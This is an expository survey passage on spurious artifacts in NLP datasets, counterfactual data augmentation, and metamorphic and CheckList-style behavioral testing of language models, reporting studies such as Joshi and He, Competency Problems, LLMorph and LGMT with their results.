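Here *I* means that, for a given label, the features vary independently, each with variance 1. The means *μᵣ* and *μₛ* both have length 1, so the two groups of features carry equally strong signals.

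A linear regression cannot distinguish the groups, even with unlimited training data. It gives them the weights *μᵣ*/3 and *μₛ*/3, whereas an ideal model would give them *μᵣ*/2 and zero.

A complete edit moves all the robust features to the average position of the other class and leaves the spurious ones unchanged. With the edited copies in the training data, the spurious features no longer predict the label, and the regression learns the ideal weights. If an edit moves only some of the robust features, the regression also gives the unedited robust features a weight of zero, because they too now appear equally often with both labels.

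Let *q* be the share of the squared robust signal, ‖*μᵣ*‖², that belongs to the edited features. Joshi and He measure error as the average squared difference between a model's output and the ideal model's output, on test data where the spurious features are unrelated to the label. Without any augmentation the error is 1/6. Their Proposition 1 is that incomplete editing gives a larger error than this whenever

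*q* < (1 + √13)/6 ≈ 0.767

This threshold is too high because of a slip in the proof. The published calculation sets the covariance between the edited and unedited robust features to zero, although both depend on the label and therefore tend to rise and fall together. With the missing term restored, the error after incomplete editing is

(1 − *q*) / (2(1 + *q*))

and it equals 1/6 when *q* is 0.5. If the edits cover a quarter of the squared signal, the error is 0.30, almost twice the error without augmentation. If they cover 70%, it is 0.09, so augmentation helps, whereas the published formula gives 0.21 and the opposite conclusion.

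Even the corrected threshold depends heavily on the test data. Suppose the spurious features point to the wrong label in the test data as strongly as they pointed to the right one in training, instead of just becoming useless. The error without augmentation then rises from 1/6 to 7/18, and edits need to cover only an eighth of the squared signal to break even. Nobody can measure *q* for real text, so only the qualitative result applies there. Incomplete edits remove useful signals along with spurious ones, and whether they help overall depends on how misleading the spurious signals will be.

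### Edits of one kind, tests of another

To test whether this happens with real edits, Joshi and He sorted the SNLI edits by type and trained RoBERTa on one type at a time. Each training set had 1,400 pairs, half originals and half their edited versions. The comparison set had 1,400 ordinary SNLI pairs. The table shows accuracy in percent on each type of edit.

| Training data | Word swapped | Words inserted | Phrase replaced | Number changed | Negation changed | Words deleted |
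|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Word swaps | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrase replacements | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Models trained on word swaps gained 4.5 points on word swaps but did worse on every other type of edit. Models trained on insertions lost 14 points on changes of negation. Training on phrase replacements lowered scores less, probably because that category is broad and covers many of the same changes as the others.

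The harm was mostly small or absent when edits made up a small share of the training data. On BoolQ, where 683 of 9,427 training examples were edits, models trained with word swaps beat the comparison model on all five types tested. When Joshi and He repeated the SNLI experiment with 7,000 pairs, a tenth of them edits, most of the losses shrank to a point or two or disappeared. The ordinary text in such a mix gives a model other chances to learn about numbers and negation.

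The variety of the edits seems to matter more than their quantity. With the training set fixed at 1,400 pairs, accuracy on MNLI rose as Joshi and He included more types of edit. It did not rise when they added more data with the same mix of edits. Augmented data gave better results than ordinary pairs only below about 2,000 examples. Above that, ordinary pairs did better, presumably because each new one could introduce something the editors had not changed. This may explain why Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton reached such a different verdict from Huang, Liu and Bowman. Stronger models also benefited less from edited data. On MNLI, BERT scored 60.2% with edited data and 59.7% with ordinary data, a difference within the noise, while RoBERTa scored 70.0% with edited data and 73.8% with ordinary data.

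Some of the editors' own habits made old artifacts worse. Pairs with a negation word in the hypothesis were more often contradictions in the edited data than in the seeds. On the "false is not true" test, models trained on edited data scored 49.6%, compared with 57.5% for models trained on ordinary pairs. On MNLI pairs that contain a negation word but are not contradictions, the scores were 55.7% and 63.3%.

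The edited data also strengthened the link between shared words and entailment. An example in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, 2025) shows how an editor could cause this. A language model had to edit a premise about a man in front of a class so that "A tall human standing" followed from it, and it inserted the word "tall". The edit is valid and very small, but a thousand like it would teach a model that a hypothesis follows when its words are in the premise. Joshi and He could not show that the stronger link made their models worse, because models trained on either kind of data scored below 10% on the test designed for word overlap.

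### When does a word count as an artifact?

Negation and word overlap were artifacts that researchers already knew to look for. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, proposed a test that needs no such suspicion. They start from a strong assumption about tasks that require understanding language: no single word should reveal anything about the label. If *xᵢ* stands for the presence of a word and there are two labels, then

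*p*(*y* | *xᵢ*) = 0.5 for every word

They call a task that meets this condition a competency problem. The condition applies even to "amazing". The word does predict positive film reviews, but a competent reader knows that it can also appear in sarcasm or after "not", and so judges the whole sentence. A program that relies on the word has learned how reviewers usually write, which helps it sort reviews but is not evidence that it understands them.

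They model a biased dataset as follows. A writer thinks of an example from an unbiased pool. If it combines word *i* with the negative label, the writer discards it with probability *rᵢ* and thinks of another. The probability that an example containing the word has the positive label is then

*p*(*y* = 1 | *xᵢ*) = 1/(2 − *rᵢ*)

Without bias, this is 0.5. If writers discard one such example in ten, it is about 0.526. Collecting more data the same way doesn't bring it closer to 0.5 and only makes the deviation easier to detect.

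The test compares the observed share *p̂* of examples with a given label, among the *n* examples that contain the word, with the share *p₀* expected if the word reveals nothing:

*z* = (*p̂* − *p₀*) / √(*p₀*(1 − *p₀*)/*n*)

A large *z* means chance is an unlikely explanation. A share of 0.526 gives a *z* of only about 0.5 for a word that occurs 100 times but about 5 for one that occurs 10,000 times. This is why large datasets have so many detectable artifacts. In SNLI, where *p₀* is one third, the phrase "is sleeping" occurs 3,737 times according to Román Jaimes, and 86% of these occurrences are in examples labeled as contradictions, which gives a *z* of about 68.

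Gardner, Merrill and colleagues applied the test to all 28,000 words in SNLI, using a much stricter threshold than usual because they were testing so many. Far more words failed than earlier studies had flagged. These included "for" and "to", which go with neutral pairs, and "there" and "near", which go with entailments. These links are weak, but models learn them. When a trained model received only a single word, words with a strong link to a label raised its probability for that label by an average of 8 to 15 percentage points more than words with a weak link did. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that a one-word input is very unnatural, so the effect in real sentences may differ.

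Artifacts could explain why the parser that failed on "They demanded talks with great urgency" got so few pairs right in that contrast set. By the same test, many of the set's combinations of verb and preposition were at or near the threshold for an artifact in the parser's training data.

Counting single words misses patterns such as word order or sentence length. To look for these, *UNMASK* (2026) uses a language model that reads unlabeled examples, proposes surface patterns that shouldn't matter, and writes each one as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text. A researcher can then count the patterns just like words.

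### When edits remove artifacts

Suppose that 80% of the texts containing a certain word are positive, and that editors leave the word in place. If every edit reverses the label, only 20% of the edited texts containing the word are positive, so the word now predicts a negative label as strongly as it predicted a positive one before. If half of the edits, chosen without regard to the word, reverse the label, the positive share in the edited set is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20% = 50%, and the word no longer predicts the label.

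*Competency Problems* proves a more general version of this. Let *sᵢ* be the probability that an edit changed the label, given that word *i* is in the edited text. If all the quantities involved are independent of each other, the edited set is free of bias for that word only if the original data had none, *sᵢ* is one half, or editors always add the word where it is missing and remove it where it is present. Editors can't meet the last condition for every word. The practical advice is to reverse the label about half the time, regardless of which words change.

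Gardner, Merrill and colleagues compared this prediction with two of the expert-written contrast sets. For BoolQ, the median *sᵢ* was 0.43, and almost all the artifacts in the questions disappeared. For the film reviews, every edit reversed the label, so *sᵢ* was 1, and the edited reviews deviated from balance about as much as the originals.

The film review result concerns only the edited texts on their own, so it is less of a failure than it seems. When each original is kept with its edited copy, a word that appears in both is perfectly balanced between the two labels. This fits the results for the Bi-LSTM, which did well on both originals and revisions only after training on both. Pairing doesn't help with the words that editors add or delete, and editors who have to make a contradiction will often add "not". The independence assumption rules out such a habit, and Gardner, Merrill and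 colleagues admit that no human editing will satisfy it.

### The case against balancing everything

If every word that predicts a label is an artifact, then almost every dataset is full of artifacts, including datasets that nobody would call biased. Jacob Eisenstein argues this in *Informativeness and Invariance* with an artificial language in which every sentence has a subject, a verb such as "is" or "isn't", and an adjective. The adjective "delicious" doesn't predict the label only if negative reviews say that food isn't delicious exactly as often as positive reviews say that it is. For the verb not to predict the label either, positive reviews must also say that food isn't bad as often as they say that it is good, and negative reviews must be balanced in the same way. People don't write in these proportions, so words can predict labels even when the dataset isn't biased.

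He also shows that a word can be balanced across labels and still matter. "Isn't" may occur equally often in positive and negative reviews, and so predict nothing, but removing it from a sentence reverses the meaning. A tester can't identify the harmful patterns from counts alone. Someone has to know the task well enough to say that "pizza" should not affect the verdict on a restaurant and "delicious" should. *Competency Problems* itself makes such an exception. It does not count some pairs of verb and preposition as artifacts, despite their strong link to the label, because grammar almost dictates the answer.

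Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, add that balancing single words isn't enough. If the training examples "very good" and "not bad" are labeled positive, and "very bad" and "not good" negative, each word appears once with each label. A model can still memorize the four phrases, and if it has learned that "very good" is positive, it will misjudge "not very good". Dataset builders could also balance pairs of words, then triples, and so on, but a model can't learn anything from a dataset in which no combination of words predicts the label.

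Their other objection is that people need defaults. A person who receives a gift is usually happy, and a reader should assume so unless told otherwise, even though some gifts are unwelcome. Similarly, a moral dataset balanced for the word "lied" would need as many innocent lies as wrongful ones. A model trained on it might handle lies about surprise parties better, but it would lose the reasonable presumption that a lie needs an excuse.

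Joshi and colleagues found a related limit in experiments on necessary features such as negation. Balancing the data did not make models equally accurate with and without the feature, and removing the feature from a model's internal representation lowered accuracy considerably. The *z* test is best understood as a way to find patterns worth examining. It can't determine which of them a model should ignore, and for moral texts that may be a moral decision.

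### When augmentation does help

The negative results concern edits by paid workers for natural language inference and, at equal cost, for yes-or-no questions. Augmentation has done better in sentiment analysis. Kaushik and colleagues compared human edits with the output of programs that rewrite positive reviews as negative ones and the reverse. BERT models trained on the human edits scored 4.9 to 21.5 points higher on Amazon reviews and 1.9 to 9.5 points higher on Yelp reviews. One likely reason is that reviews of all kinds use much the same words of praise and blame, so edits to a few thousand film reviews cover much of what matters for other products. In natural language inference, one sentence can contradict another in far more varied ways.

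Later work on sentiment suggests that useful edits need not be minimal or written by people. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) describes machine-written edits that change more of the text than minimal ones do. Training on them gave better results than training on the workers' edits in most tests on other kinds of text. The workers' edits still gave better results on human-edited test reviews, perhaps just because those reviews resemble them. In *CREST* (2023), adding machine-written edits equal to 4% of the IMDb data improved results on every other dataset tested, and by more than human edits did. When the amount grew to 85%, results on other datasets began to fall. Joshi and He's account would predict this if the additional edits mostly repeated the same kinds of changes.

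Román Jaimes tried to prevent these problems. He searched SNLI for the two-word phrases most strongly linked to a label, then had GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, edit the premises of pairs that contained them. The hypothesis stayed fixed, so each phrase appeared equally often with conflicting labels. Two language models checked every edit, and he kept only the edits that both approved. During training he mixed the edited pairs and their originals with an equal number of ordinary pairs, freshly sampled for each pass through the data.

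After this extra training, a small model got both versions right on 81.0% of the test pairs, up from 63.5%. Its accuracy on ordinary SNLI pairs was 88.4%, one point lower than without the training. But the 468 test pairs came from the same procedure as the training pairs and targeted phrases found in the same way. The improvement is therefore comparable to the 79.7% for word swaps in Joshi and He's table, where training and test edits were also of the same kind. It is still unknown whether the model would do better on MNLI or on edits by people.

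Faulty edits can cancel the benefit of training on edited data. In *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had language models write edits in six languages. Training on these edits gave mixed results, which they attribute partly to errors in the edits. In *Macro* (2026), edits from a model trained to produce better ones raised accuracy on two topic-classification datasets, while edits from plain prompting lowered it by 0.8% and 2.2%.

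Editing for one quality can also shift others. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) concerns reward models, programs that score a language model's answers so that developers can train it to give better ones. A language model improves or degrades an answer in one respect, such as accuracy, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version. But the improved answer may also be longer or more formal, so the reward model may learn to prefer longer answers. The remedy is to add pairs of answers that differ in those other ways and label them as ties. The ties give the model examples of changes to ignore, which are missing from data in which every edit changes the label.

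### Faults in the pairs themselves

The edits discussed so far were mostly sound individually, and the problems came from features they shared. In tests for stereotypes, however, many of the individual sentence pairs turned out to be faulty. The two sentences in a pair typically differ in the social group they mention, and a tester checks, for example, whether a language model assigns a higher probability to the stereotypical one.

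Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021), in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, examined four such benchmarks, including Zhao and colleagues' sentences about occupations. Some problems lay in the idea behind a pair, as it was often unclear which stereotype a sentence expressed, or whether it expressed a harmful one at all. Others lay in the execution, such as edits that changed more than the group, groups that were not comparable, and grammar or spelling errors.

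Suppose that one sentence calls people from Ghana poor and the other calls people from Paris poor. The edit has replaced a country with a city as well as one group with another. If a model assigns the first sentence a higher probability, it may have learned a stereotype about Ghanaians, or it may have been trained on more sentences about the poverty of countries than of cities. Averaging over many pairs won't remove the problem if the editors made the same kind of mistake throughout. The *z* test wouldn't find it either, because it checks how often a word occurs with a label, not what the two sentences compare, so someone has to read the pairs to find the mistake.

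## Metamorphic testing without an answer key

Most of the edited pairs discussed so far came with labels, or at least with people who could agree on them. Testers of ordinary software often have neither, so they lack an oracle, which is a practical way to tell if an output is correct. This is called the oracle problem. For example, to directly check the output of a program that finds the shortest route between two points on a large map, a tester would have to compare it with every other route, and the number of routes grows exponentially with the number of junctions.

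If every street is two-way, the shortest route from A to B is as long as the shortest route from B to A. The tester can therefore check the program without knowing the right length, by running it in both directions and comparing the results. If the two lengths differ, at least one answer is wrong.

### New tests from passed tests

Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) first described the method in *Metamorphic Testing*. They also wanted to get more out of tests that a program had already passed, which testers tended to set aside because they revealed no errors. Chen, Cheung and Yiu instead assumed that the program still had a bug, and used the correct answer to decide what to try next.

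One of their examples is a program that looks up a number in a sorted list. It checks the middle entry, discards the half that can't contain the number, and repeats. The faulty version skips one entry too many whenever it moves to the upper half. In the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40, it correctly finds 25 at position 6, so it passes the first test. The next tests look up 18 and 40, the neighbors of 25, and the program reports that neither is in the list.

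Here the tester can read the right answers off the list. The route problem is harder, and the method became most useful for problems like it. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2018), a review published twenty years later, describes its success with compilers, which turn code into instructions for a machine. Researchers ran a program on some input, noted which statements never ran, and deleted them. On that input, the compiled program should behave as before. This check exposed more than 100 faults in GCC and LLVM, two widely used compilers.

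### What a metamorphic relation is

A metamorphic relation is a rule about two or more inputs and their outputs. If *f* is the function that a program is supposed to compute, the usual form is

*Rᵢ*(*x₁*, …, *xₙ*) ⇒ *Rₒ*(*f*(*x₁*), …, *f*(*xₙ*)), with *n* ≥ 2

The input relation *Rᵢ* defines how the inputs are related, and the output relation *Rₒ* defines how the outputs must then be related. In the map example, *Rᵢ* requires the two inputs to name the same points in opposite order, and *Rₒ* requires the routes to be equally long. The tester starts with a source input and constructs a follow-up input so that the pair satisfies *Rᵢ*. When the inputs are texts, these are the source case and its variant. The tester then runs the program on both and reports a violation if *Rₒ* does not hold.

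An invariance relation requires the output to stay the same, while a directional relation requires it to change in a stated direction. For example, adding praise to a review should raise its sentiment score. Some relations don't separate fully into an input part and an output part. For example, if the shortest route from A to B passes through C, the shortest routes from A to C and from C to B must add up to the length of the route from A to B. The tester can't choose C for the later inputs until the program has produced its first route.

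A program that violates a metamorphic relation has a fault, but a faulty program can still satisfy one, so testers combine relations. Chen, Kuo and colleagues cite an experiment on six programs in which an average of three to six diverse relations revealed at least 90% of the faults that an oracle would have revealed. This is encouraging for conventional software, where testers can often prove that a relation holds.

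### Why numbers are safe and texts are not

In a magazine column on the method, Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, uses the squaring of numbers as an example. A number and its negative have the same square:

*x₂* = −*x₁* ⇒ *f*(*x₁*) = *f*(*x₂*)

Suppose a program meant to square numbers returns 151,321 for 389 and 151,231 for −389. A tester who can't multiply still knows that at least one answer is wrong, because algebra guarantees that a number and its negative have the same square. Negating the input satisfies the input relation exactly, and comparing two whole numbers takes no judgment, so any violation must come from an error in the program. The test can still miss errors. A program that only drops the minus sign would return 389 for both inputs and pass.

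Under another relation, misspelling a word in a question should not change the answer. One program that makes such edits turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into "What is the apitpul of Chile?" Suppose a model answers "Santiago" to the original and "unknown" to the variant. The test reports a violation, but many people would not understand the second question either. *Rᵢ* did not hold, because it requires the meaning to stay recognizable after the edit.

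The comparison can also go wrong, because it requires judging whether two answers mean the same thing. "Santiago" and "It's Santiago", for example, are the same answer but different strings of characters.

Even the relation may be unsound. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, illustrates an invariance relation by changing "The movie is good" to "The movie is excellent". The relation holds if the only possible outputs are positive, neutral and negative. If the output is a score, the second sentence should get a higher one, so a test that requires equal scores will penalize a model for scoring the sentences correctly.

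### LLMorph and its 36 relations

To find out how much these problems matter in practice, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, ran the method on a large scale and then read a sample of the results. They searched 1,024 papers and found 44 that stated metamorphic relations for language tasks, leaving out papers concerned only with fairness or bias. From these 44 they extracted 191 different relations covering 24 tasks. Invariance was the most common requirement.

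They then wrote a program, LLMorph, that implements 36 of the relations, and applied it to four tasks:

- **Question answering:** the model answers a question using only a given passage.
- **Natural language inference:** the model judges pairs from SNLI.
- **Sentiment analysis:** the model scores how positive or negative a sentence from a film review is.
- **Relation extraction:** the model names the relation between two people or things in a text.

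The study used 1,000 source cases for each task. Ordinary code made the simple edits, such as swapping letters or adding an unrelated sentence, and a language model made the harder ones, such as paraphrases. The model under test received the same instructions throughout, so only the text changed. For tasks with free-form answers, another small model scored the similarity of the two answers on a scale up to 1. LLMorph treated answers as equivalent if they scored above 0.8. Where a relation required a different answer, it treated them as different if they scored below 0.4.

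*LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026), a later description of the software, gives an example of a real failure. OpenAI's GPT-4o received a passage in which the area where a glacier forms is called a cirque, along with a question about what features glaciers form. It correctly answered "unknown", since the answer isn't in the passage. After LLMorph inserted random spaces, GPT-4o answered "cirque".

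The main experiment consisted of about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2. Newer models have superseded all three, so the results are now more useful as evidence about the method than about the models. On average, the models violated a relation in 18% of tests. GPT-4 had the lowest rate, 14%, and Hermes 2 the highest, 21%. The rate varied more by task, with 12% for question answering and 32% for relation extraction.

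Failure rates varied even more between individual metamorphic relations. One covers relationships that run in one direction, such as parent to child. If the tester swaps the two people, the model should name the opposite relationship, but it failed to do so in 80% of tests. The models almost never broke the rule that if one sentence implies a second and the second implies a third, the first must not contradict the third. This rule is easy to satisfy because it rules out only one of three answers.

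### Wrong answers that stay wrong

The method doesn't need labels, but the source cases had them, so Cho and colleagues could check whether the model answered each source case correctly and compare this with the result of the metamorphic test. The average shares of all tests were as follows; they add up to 101% because of rounding.

| Answer to the source case | Relation satisfied | Relation violated |
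|---|---|---|
| Correct | 53% | 11% |
| Wrong | 27% | 10% |

The model got 37% of source cases wrong. In 27% of tests, it got the source case wrong but still passed, usually, it seems, because it made the same mistake on the variant. The metamorphic tests therefore caught only about a quarter of its wrong answers.

The labels for relation extraction partly explain this. Charles II was both the son and the successor of Charles I, but only one relation, picked at random from those listed for a text, counted as correct. By that standard, 87% of the answers to source cases in this task were wrong. The figure for natural language inference is clearer because its three possible answers are easy to compare. The models were wrong on 29% of source cases in that task, and the tests caught about a fifth of those errors.

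Cho and colleagues regard the 11% in the top right corner as the main benefit, since checking the source answers alone would have missed these failures. The benefit is smaller when the source cases have labels, because with an invariance relation a tester can copy the label to the variant and check the answer against it. Without labels, metamorphic testing finds errors that would otherwise go unnoticed, but a low violation rate is no evidence that the answers are right.

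### Which violations were real?

Cho and colleagues then read three randomly chosen violations for each combination of model, task and relation. They divided the sample among themselves, so it seems only one person judged each violation. They looked at both texts and both answers and decided whether the model had really made a mistake.

The sample size was almost certainly 967. The paper gives that figure in its method and results sections but 937 in its introduction, and the software description and Terragni's column repeat 937. There were three models and 108 combinations of task and relation, so taking three violations per combination for each model would make 972. A few combinations with fewer than three violations would account for the missing five.

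About 62% of the sampled violations were real. This is an average over combinations, and a relation that failed in 1% of tests contributed as many examples as one that failed in 80%, so the share of all violations that were real may differ. It would therefore be a mistake to multiply 18% by 62% to get a true failure rate of 11%.

Bad edits were the most common cause of false violations. Some edits changed too much, like the misspelling of "capital", and others changed too little when the relation required a different answer. Problems with comparing outputs were the other main cause. In question answering, 31% of the false violations occurred because the software did not recognize that "unknown" and a similar reply meant the same thing. In relation extraction, 24% occurred because the model gave two different answers that were both correct, such as "son" and "successor". Natural language inference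 had no comparison problems.

Only one violation in the sample came from a relation that made no sense for the text. This may be because Cho and colleagues chose the 36 relations carefully, partly for being easy to understand. The result also reflects the tasks, since people rarely dispute that a question means the same thing after its capitalization changes.

Earlier studies of metamorphic testing for language tasks also reported false violations, with shares from 0% to 57% depending on the task and the relation. For LLMorph, the share ranged from 0% to 70%, so testers can learn little from an average about the particular relation they plan to use.

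### Why repeating the test does not remove bad edits

Models sometimes give different answers to the same text, so it seems sensible to repeat a test and keep only the violations that recur. Cho and colleagues reran all 99,099 failed tests nine more times on the same texts. Of these, 28% failed in all ten runs and 8% never failed again.

They then checked how many of the violations they had read by hand recurred in all ten runs. The share was 21% for real violations, 46% for false ones caused by bad edits, and 0% to 11% for false ones caused by faulty comparisons, depending on the kind of fault. Those caused by faulty comparisons recurred less because the model often worded its answer differently the next time, and the software then recognized the match.

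Violations caused by bad edits probably recur so often because the edited text is the same on every run. A model that reasonably fails to understand "Apitpul" will keep failing. If an edit has really changed the question, a good model should give a different answer from the original every time. A bad edit can therefore produce a more stable violation than a real weakness in the model does.

Suppose 100 violations include 60 real ones and 20 caused by bad edits. A tester who keeps only the violations that appear in all ten runs is left with about 13 real ones and 9 caused by bad edits. Repetition has removed most of the real failures and made bad edits a larger share of what remains. The tester can find the bad edits only by checking the texts themselves.

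Repetition is still necessary for a different reason, which is to measure how often answers change without an edit. One of the 36 relations requires the model to give the same answer when a tester submits the same text again. The models violated it in 10% of tests, a noise floor that includes any mistakes in comparing the answers. Inserting a word, tested on the same mix of tasks, led to violations in 17% of tests. Changing capital letters led to violations in 10%, so that edit may have had no effect, although the mix of tasks was somewhat different.

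Cho and colleagues concluded that inconsistency between runs was not a major concern. That seems too optimistic when the average failure rate of 18% includes so much variation unrelated to the edits. Reading the violations would not reveal this variation. If a model gives two different answers by chance, a reader will rightly count the violation as the model's fault, even though the edit did not cause it.

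Terragni recommends a use that is less sensitive to these problems. A company can run the same tests whenever it changes its model or its instructions, and watch whether the failure rate moves. He suggests starting with five to ten relations written for the system. The bad edits are the same each time, so they add a similar amount to the failure rate before and after a change. The failure rate doesn't measure how often the system is wrong, but a sudden rise is a good reason to investigate.

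### Relations derived from logic

The survey by Zheng and colleagues covers 93 studies published up to April 2026 that combine metamorphic testing with language models. Seventy test language models, 34 use them to build the tests, and 11 do both. Zheng and colleagues count CheckList, a collection of behavioral tests covered in the next section, among the early examples. Two studies from 2026 deal directly with bad edits.

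In *LGMT*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to rule out bad edits by editing logical formulas instead of words. They give the example of "My car has four wheels", which implies that the speaker owns a car. If an editing program replaces "car" with the more general word "vehicle", the sentence no longer implies this, because the vehicle might be a quad bike. A model that changes its answer from "yes" to "unknown" is right, but a test that requires the same answer will report a violation.

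Their source cases come from three existing datasets of logic problems, in which each sentence has a matching formula. A program rewrites one of the formulas using a law of logic, and a language model translates the result into English. For instance, "All birds can fly" becomes "Anything that cannot fly is not a bird", which is true in exactly the same circumstances. If Tweety is a bird, both versions imply that Tweety can fly. The model under test has to classify a conclusion as true, false or unknown given the premises, and its answer should be the same for both versions.

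They used 20 types of rewrite to make 3,091 pairs and tested six models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The violation rate ranged from 20.8% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet to 29.4% for DeepSeek Reasoner, and it also depended on what the rewrite changed.

| What the edit changes | Example | Average violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| The conclusion | Adding "or five times five equals one" | 33.8% |
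| Names and terms | "Social media application" becomes "property P" | 33.1% |
| The form of a statement | "All A are B" becomes "everything is either not A or B" | 24.8% |
| The set of premises | Putting the premises in a different order | 16.3% |

Chance variation probably explains some of these violations. Zhou and colleagues used the most predictable setting wherever a model allowed it, but Zheng and colleagues note that answers can vary even then. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, though, because edits to the set of premises, which include repeating one, led to violations half as often as edits to the conclusion, and chance alone would affect both about equally. The models seem to rely partly on familiar words and phrasing. Some of the rewrites are also awkward, so a violation may result from difficulty with strange English rather than with logic.

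These results also show how often metamorphic tests miss wrong answers. GPT-5.2 answered both versions correctly in 56.8% of pairs, gave two different answers in 26.8%, and gave the same wrong answer twice in 16.4%. A metamorphic test would pass every pair with matching answers, but more than a fifth of those pairs were wrong both times. Across the six models, the share of pairs with the same wrong answer ranged from 13.9% to 22.2%.

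The violation rate can even stay nearly the same when a model improves greatly, so a tester without labels would miss the improvement. When Zhou and colleagues added worked examples to the instructions for OpenAI's o4-mini, its violation rate only fell from 22.1% to 21.8%. But the share of pairs with the same wrong answer fell from 21.7% to 10.6%, and the share with two correct answers rose from 56.2% to 67.6%.

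Zhou and colleagues report that only 1.38% of violations were false, compared with 38% in the sample that Cho and colleagues read. The figures are not comparable because people did not read most of Zhou and colleagues' sample. A language model, GPT-5.4, screened 360 violations for errors in translating the formulas back into English and flagged 54. People checked only those 54 and confirmed that four were bad translations. The fifth false violation was a misread output. If GPT-5.4 missed a problem in 5% of the other 306, the true share of false violations would be nearly 6%.

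The screening also compared each variant with its formula, not with the original English. If a formula in the dataset did not quite match its sentence, even a perfect translation of the rewritten formula would differ in meaning from the source case. Even so, the share of false violations is probably well below 38%, because the logical step cannot introduce errors and there are only three possible answers to compare. However, the method works only for texts that someone can write as formulas, and few ordinary texts can be written that way.

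### Choosing the word and checking the edit

In *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, Chen and Besenk (2026) used only ordinary text and checked the edits afterward. They tested small models, each trained for a single task: judging film reviews, sorting news articles by topic, or sorting software users' reports into bugs, requests and questions.

The "explanation" in the title is a score for how much each word influences the model's output. The most effective way to calculate it was to hide one word at a time. If *f*(*x*) is the model's score for its original answer and *t* is the hidden word, the influence of *t* is

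*a*(*t*) = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without *t*)

A language model then removes the most influential word or replaces it with a weaker one, such as "good" for "superb". In another kind of edit, it inserts a distracting word. The variants then go through two automatic checks. In the first, a natural language inference model estimates the probability that the source case entails the variant and the probability that the variant entails the source case, and both must exceed 0.08. The second rejects variants that are much less fluent than the original.

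The checks lowered the measured failure rate about tenfold in one test. When a program deleted the most influential word from film reviews, one model changed its verdict on 17.57% of all variants, but on only 1.71% of those that passed both checks. This is expected because the most influential word in a review is often the one that expresses the opinion, and deleting it may well change the correct label.

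However, some of the discarded variants were fine. Chen and Besenk asked paid workers whether a sample of edits had preserved the label. The workers approved 179 (94.7%) of the 189 edits that passed the entailment check, and 66 of the 108 it rejected. (The paper's table appears to swap the headings for the two kinds of error, but its percentages make the meaning clear.) The true failure rate may therefore lie between the two figures. A strict check is reasonable for collecting convincing examples of failure, but it isn't a good way to measure how often a model fails.

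The new method produced 2.30 times as many verified failures as simpler ways of editing. Most of that gain seems to come from having a language model write the edits, not from choosing the word by its influence. When a language model weakened or removed the most influential word, 4.63% of the variants led to verified failures, compared with 3.91% for a randomly chosen word. For inserted words, the choice of location made almost no difference (2.76% against 2.67%).

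The influence scores are more useful for explaining failures than for producing them. One news classifier changed its answer about an article on European stocks when the edit removed "(AFP)", the name of a news agency. Other models stopped classifying a report as a bug when the word "bug" was removed, although the report still quoted an error message. These are the same kind of artifacts found in SNLI, but the testers found them by examining what the models relied on instead of counting words in the data.

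Chen and Besenk acknowledge that the checks are not an oracle. The entailment check relies on a natural language inference model, which may have learned shortcuts of its own. One of their example edits changes "It provides a fresh perspective" to "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective". The variant gets an entailment score of 0.65, far above the threshold, and is fluent enough to pass the other check. A model that switches from positive to negative on this sentence would fail the test, although most readers would probably switch too.

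## Behavioral test suites and templates

Testers have to decide which metamorphic relations to write, and without a plan they tend to test the same few things, such as typos and synonyms. A behavioral test suite is a planned collection of small tests, each for one thing that a model should be able to do. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, the best-known method for planning such a suite.

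CheckList is a grid. Each row is a capability, such as handling negation, recognizing names, coping with typos or following the order of events. The columns are three types of test:

- **Minimum functionality test:** a set of simple, labeled examples of one behavior. For instance, a sentiment program should classify "I didn't love the food" as negative.
- **Invariance test:** an edit that should leave the answer unchanged. If a tweet to an airline mentions flying to Cuba, changing "Cuba" to "Canada" should not affect its sentiment.
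- **Directional expectation test:** an edit that should move the answer in a known direction, or at least not in the wrong one. Adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make its score more positive.

Only minimum functionality tests need labels, and the tester can keep the examples so simple that nobody would dispute the labels. The tester tries to fill each cell of the grid, though some combinations make no sense for a given task.

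### From one template to many cases

Writing hundreds of sentences by hand is slow, so CheckList's users can write templates instead. A template is a sentence with slots, and each slot has a list of words that can fill it. One template for sentiment analysis is

I {NEGATION} {POSITIVE VERB} the {THING}.

Take two negations ("didn't" and "can't say I"), two verbs ("love" and "like") and three things ("food", "flight" and "service"). A program combines every entry with every entry in the other lists, which gives

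2 × 2 × 3 = 12

sentences, all of them negative. Ten entries in each list would give 1,000. To help fill the lists, CheckList includes a language model that suggests words for a blank. For "I really ___ the flight", it suggests "enjoyed", "loved" and "regret", among others, and the user sorts them into positive and negative.

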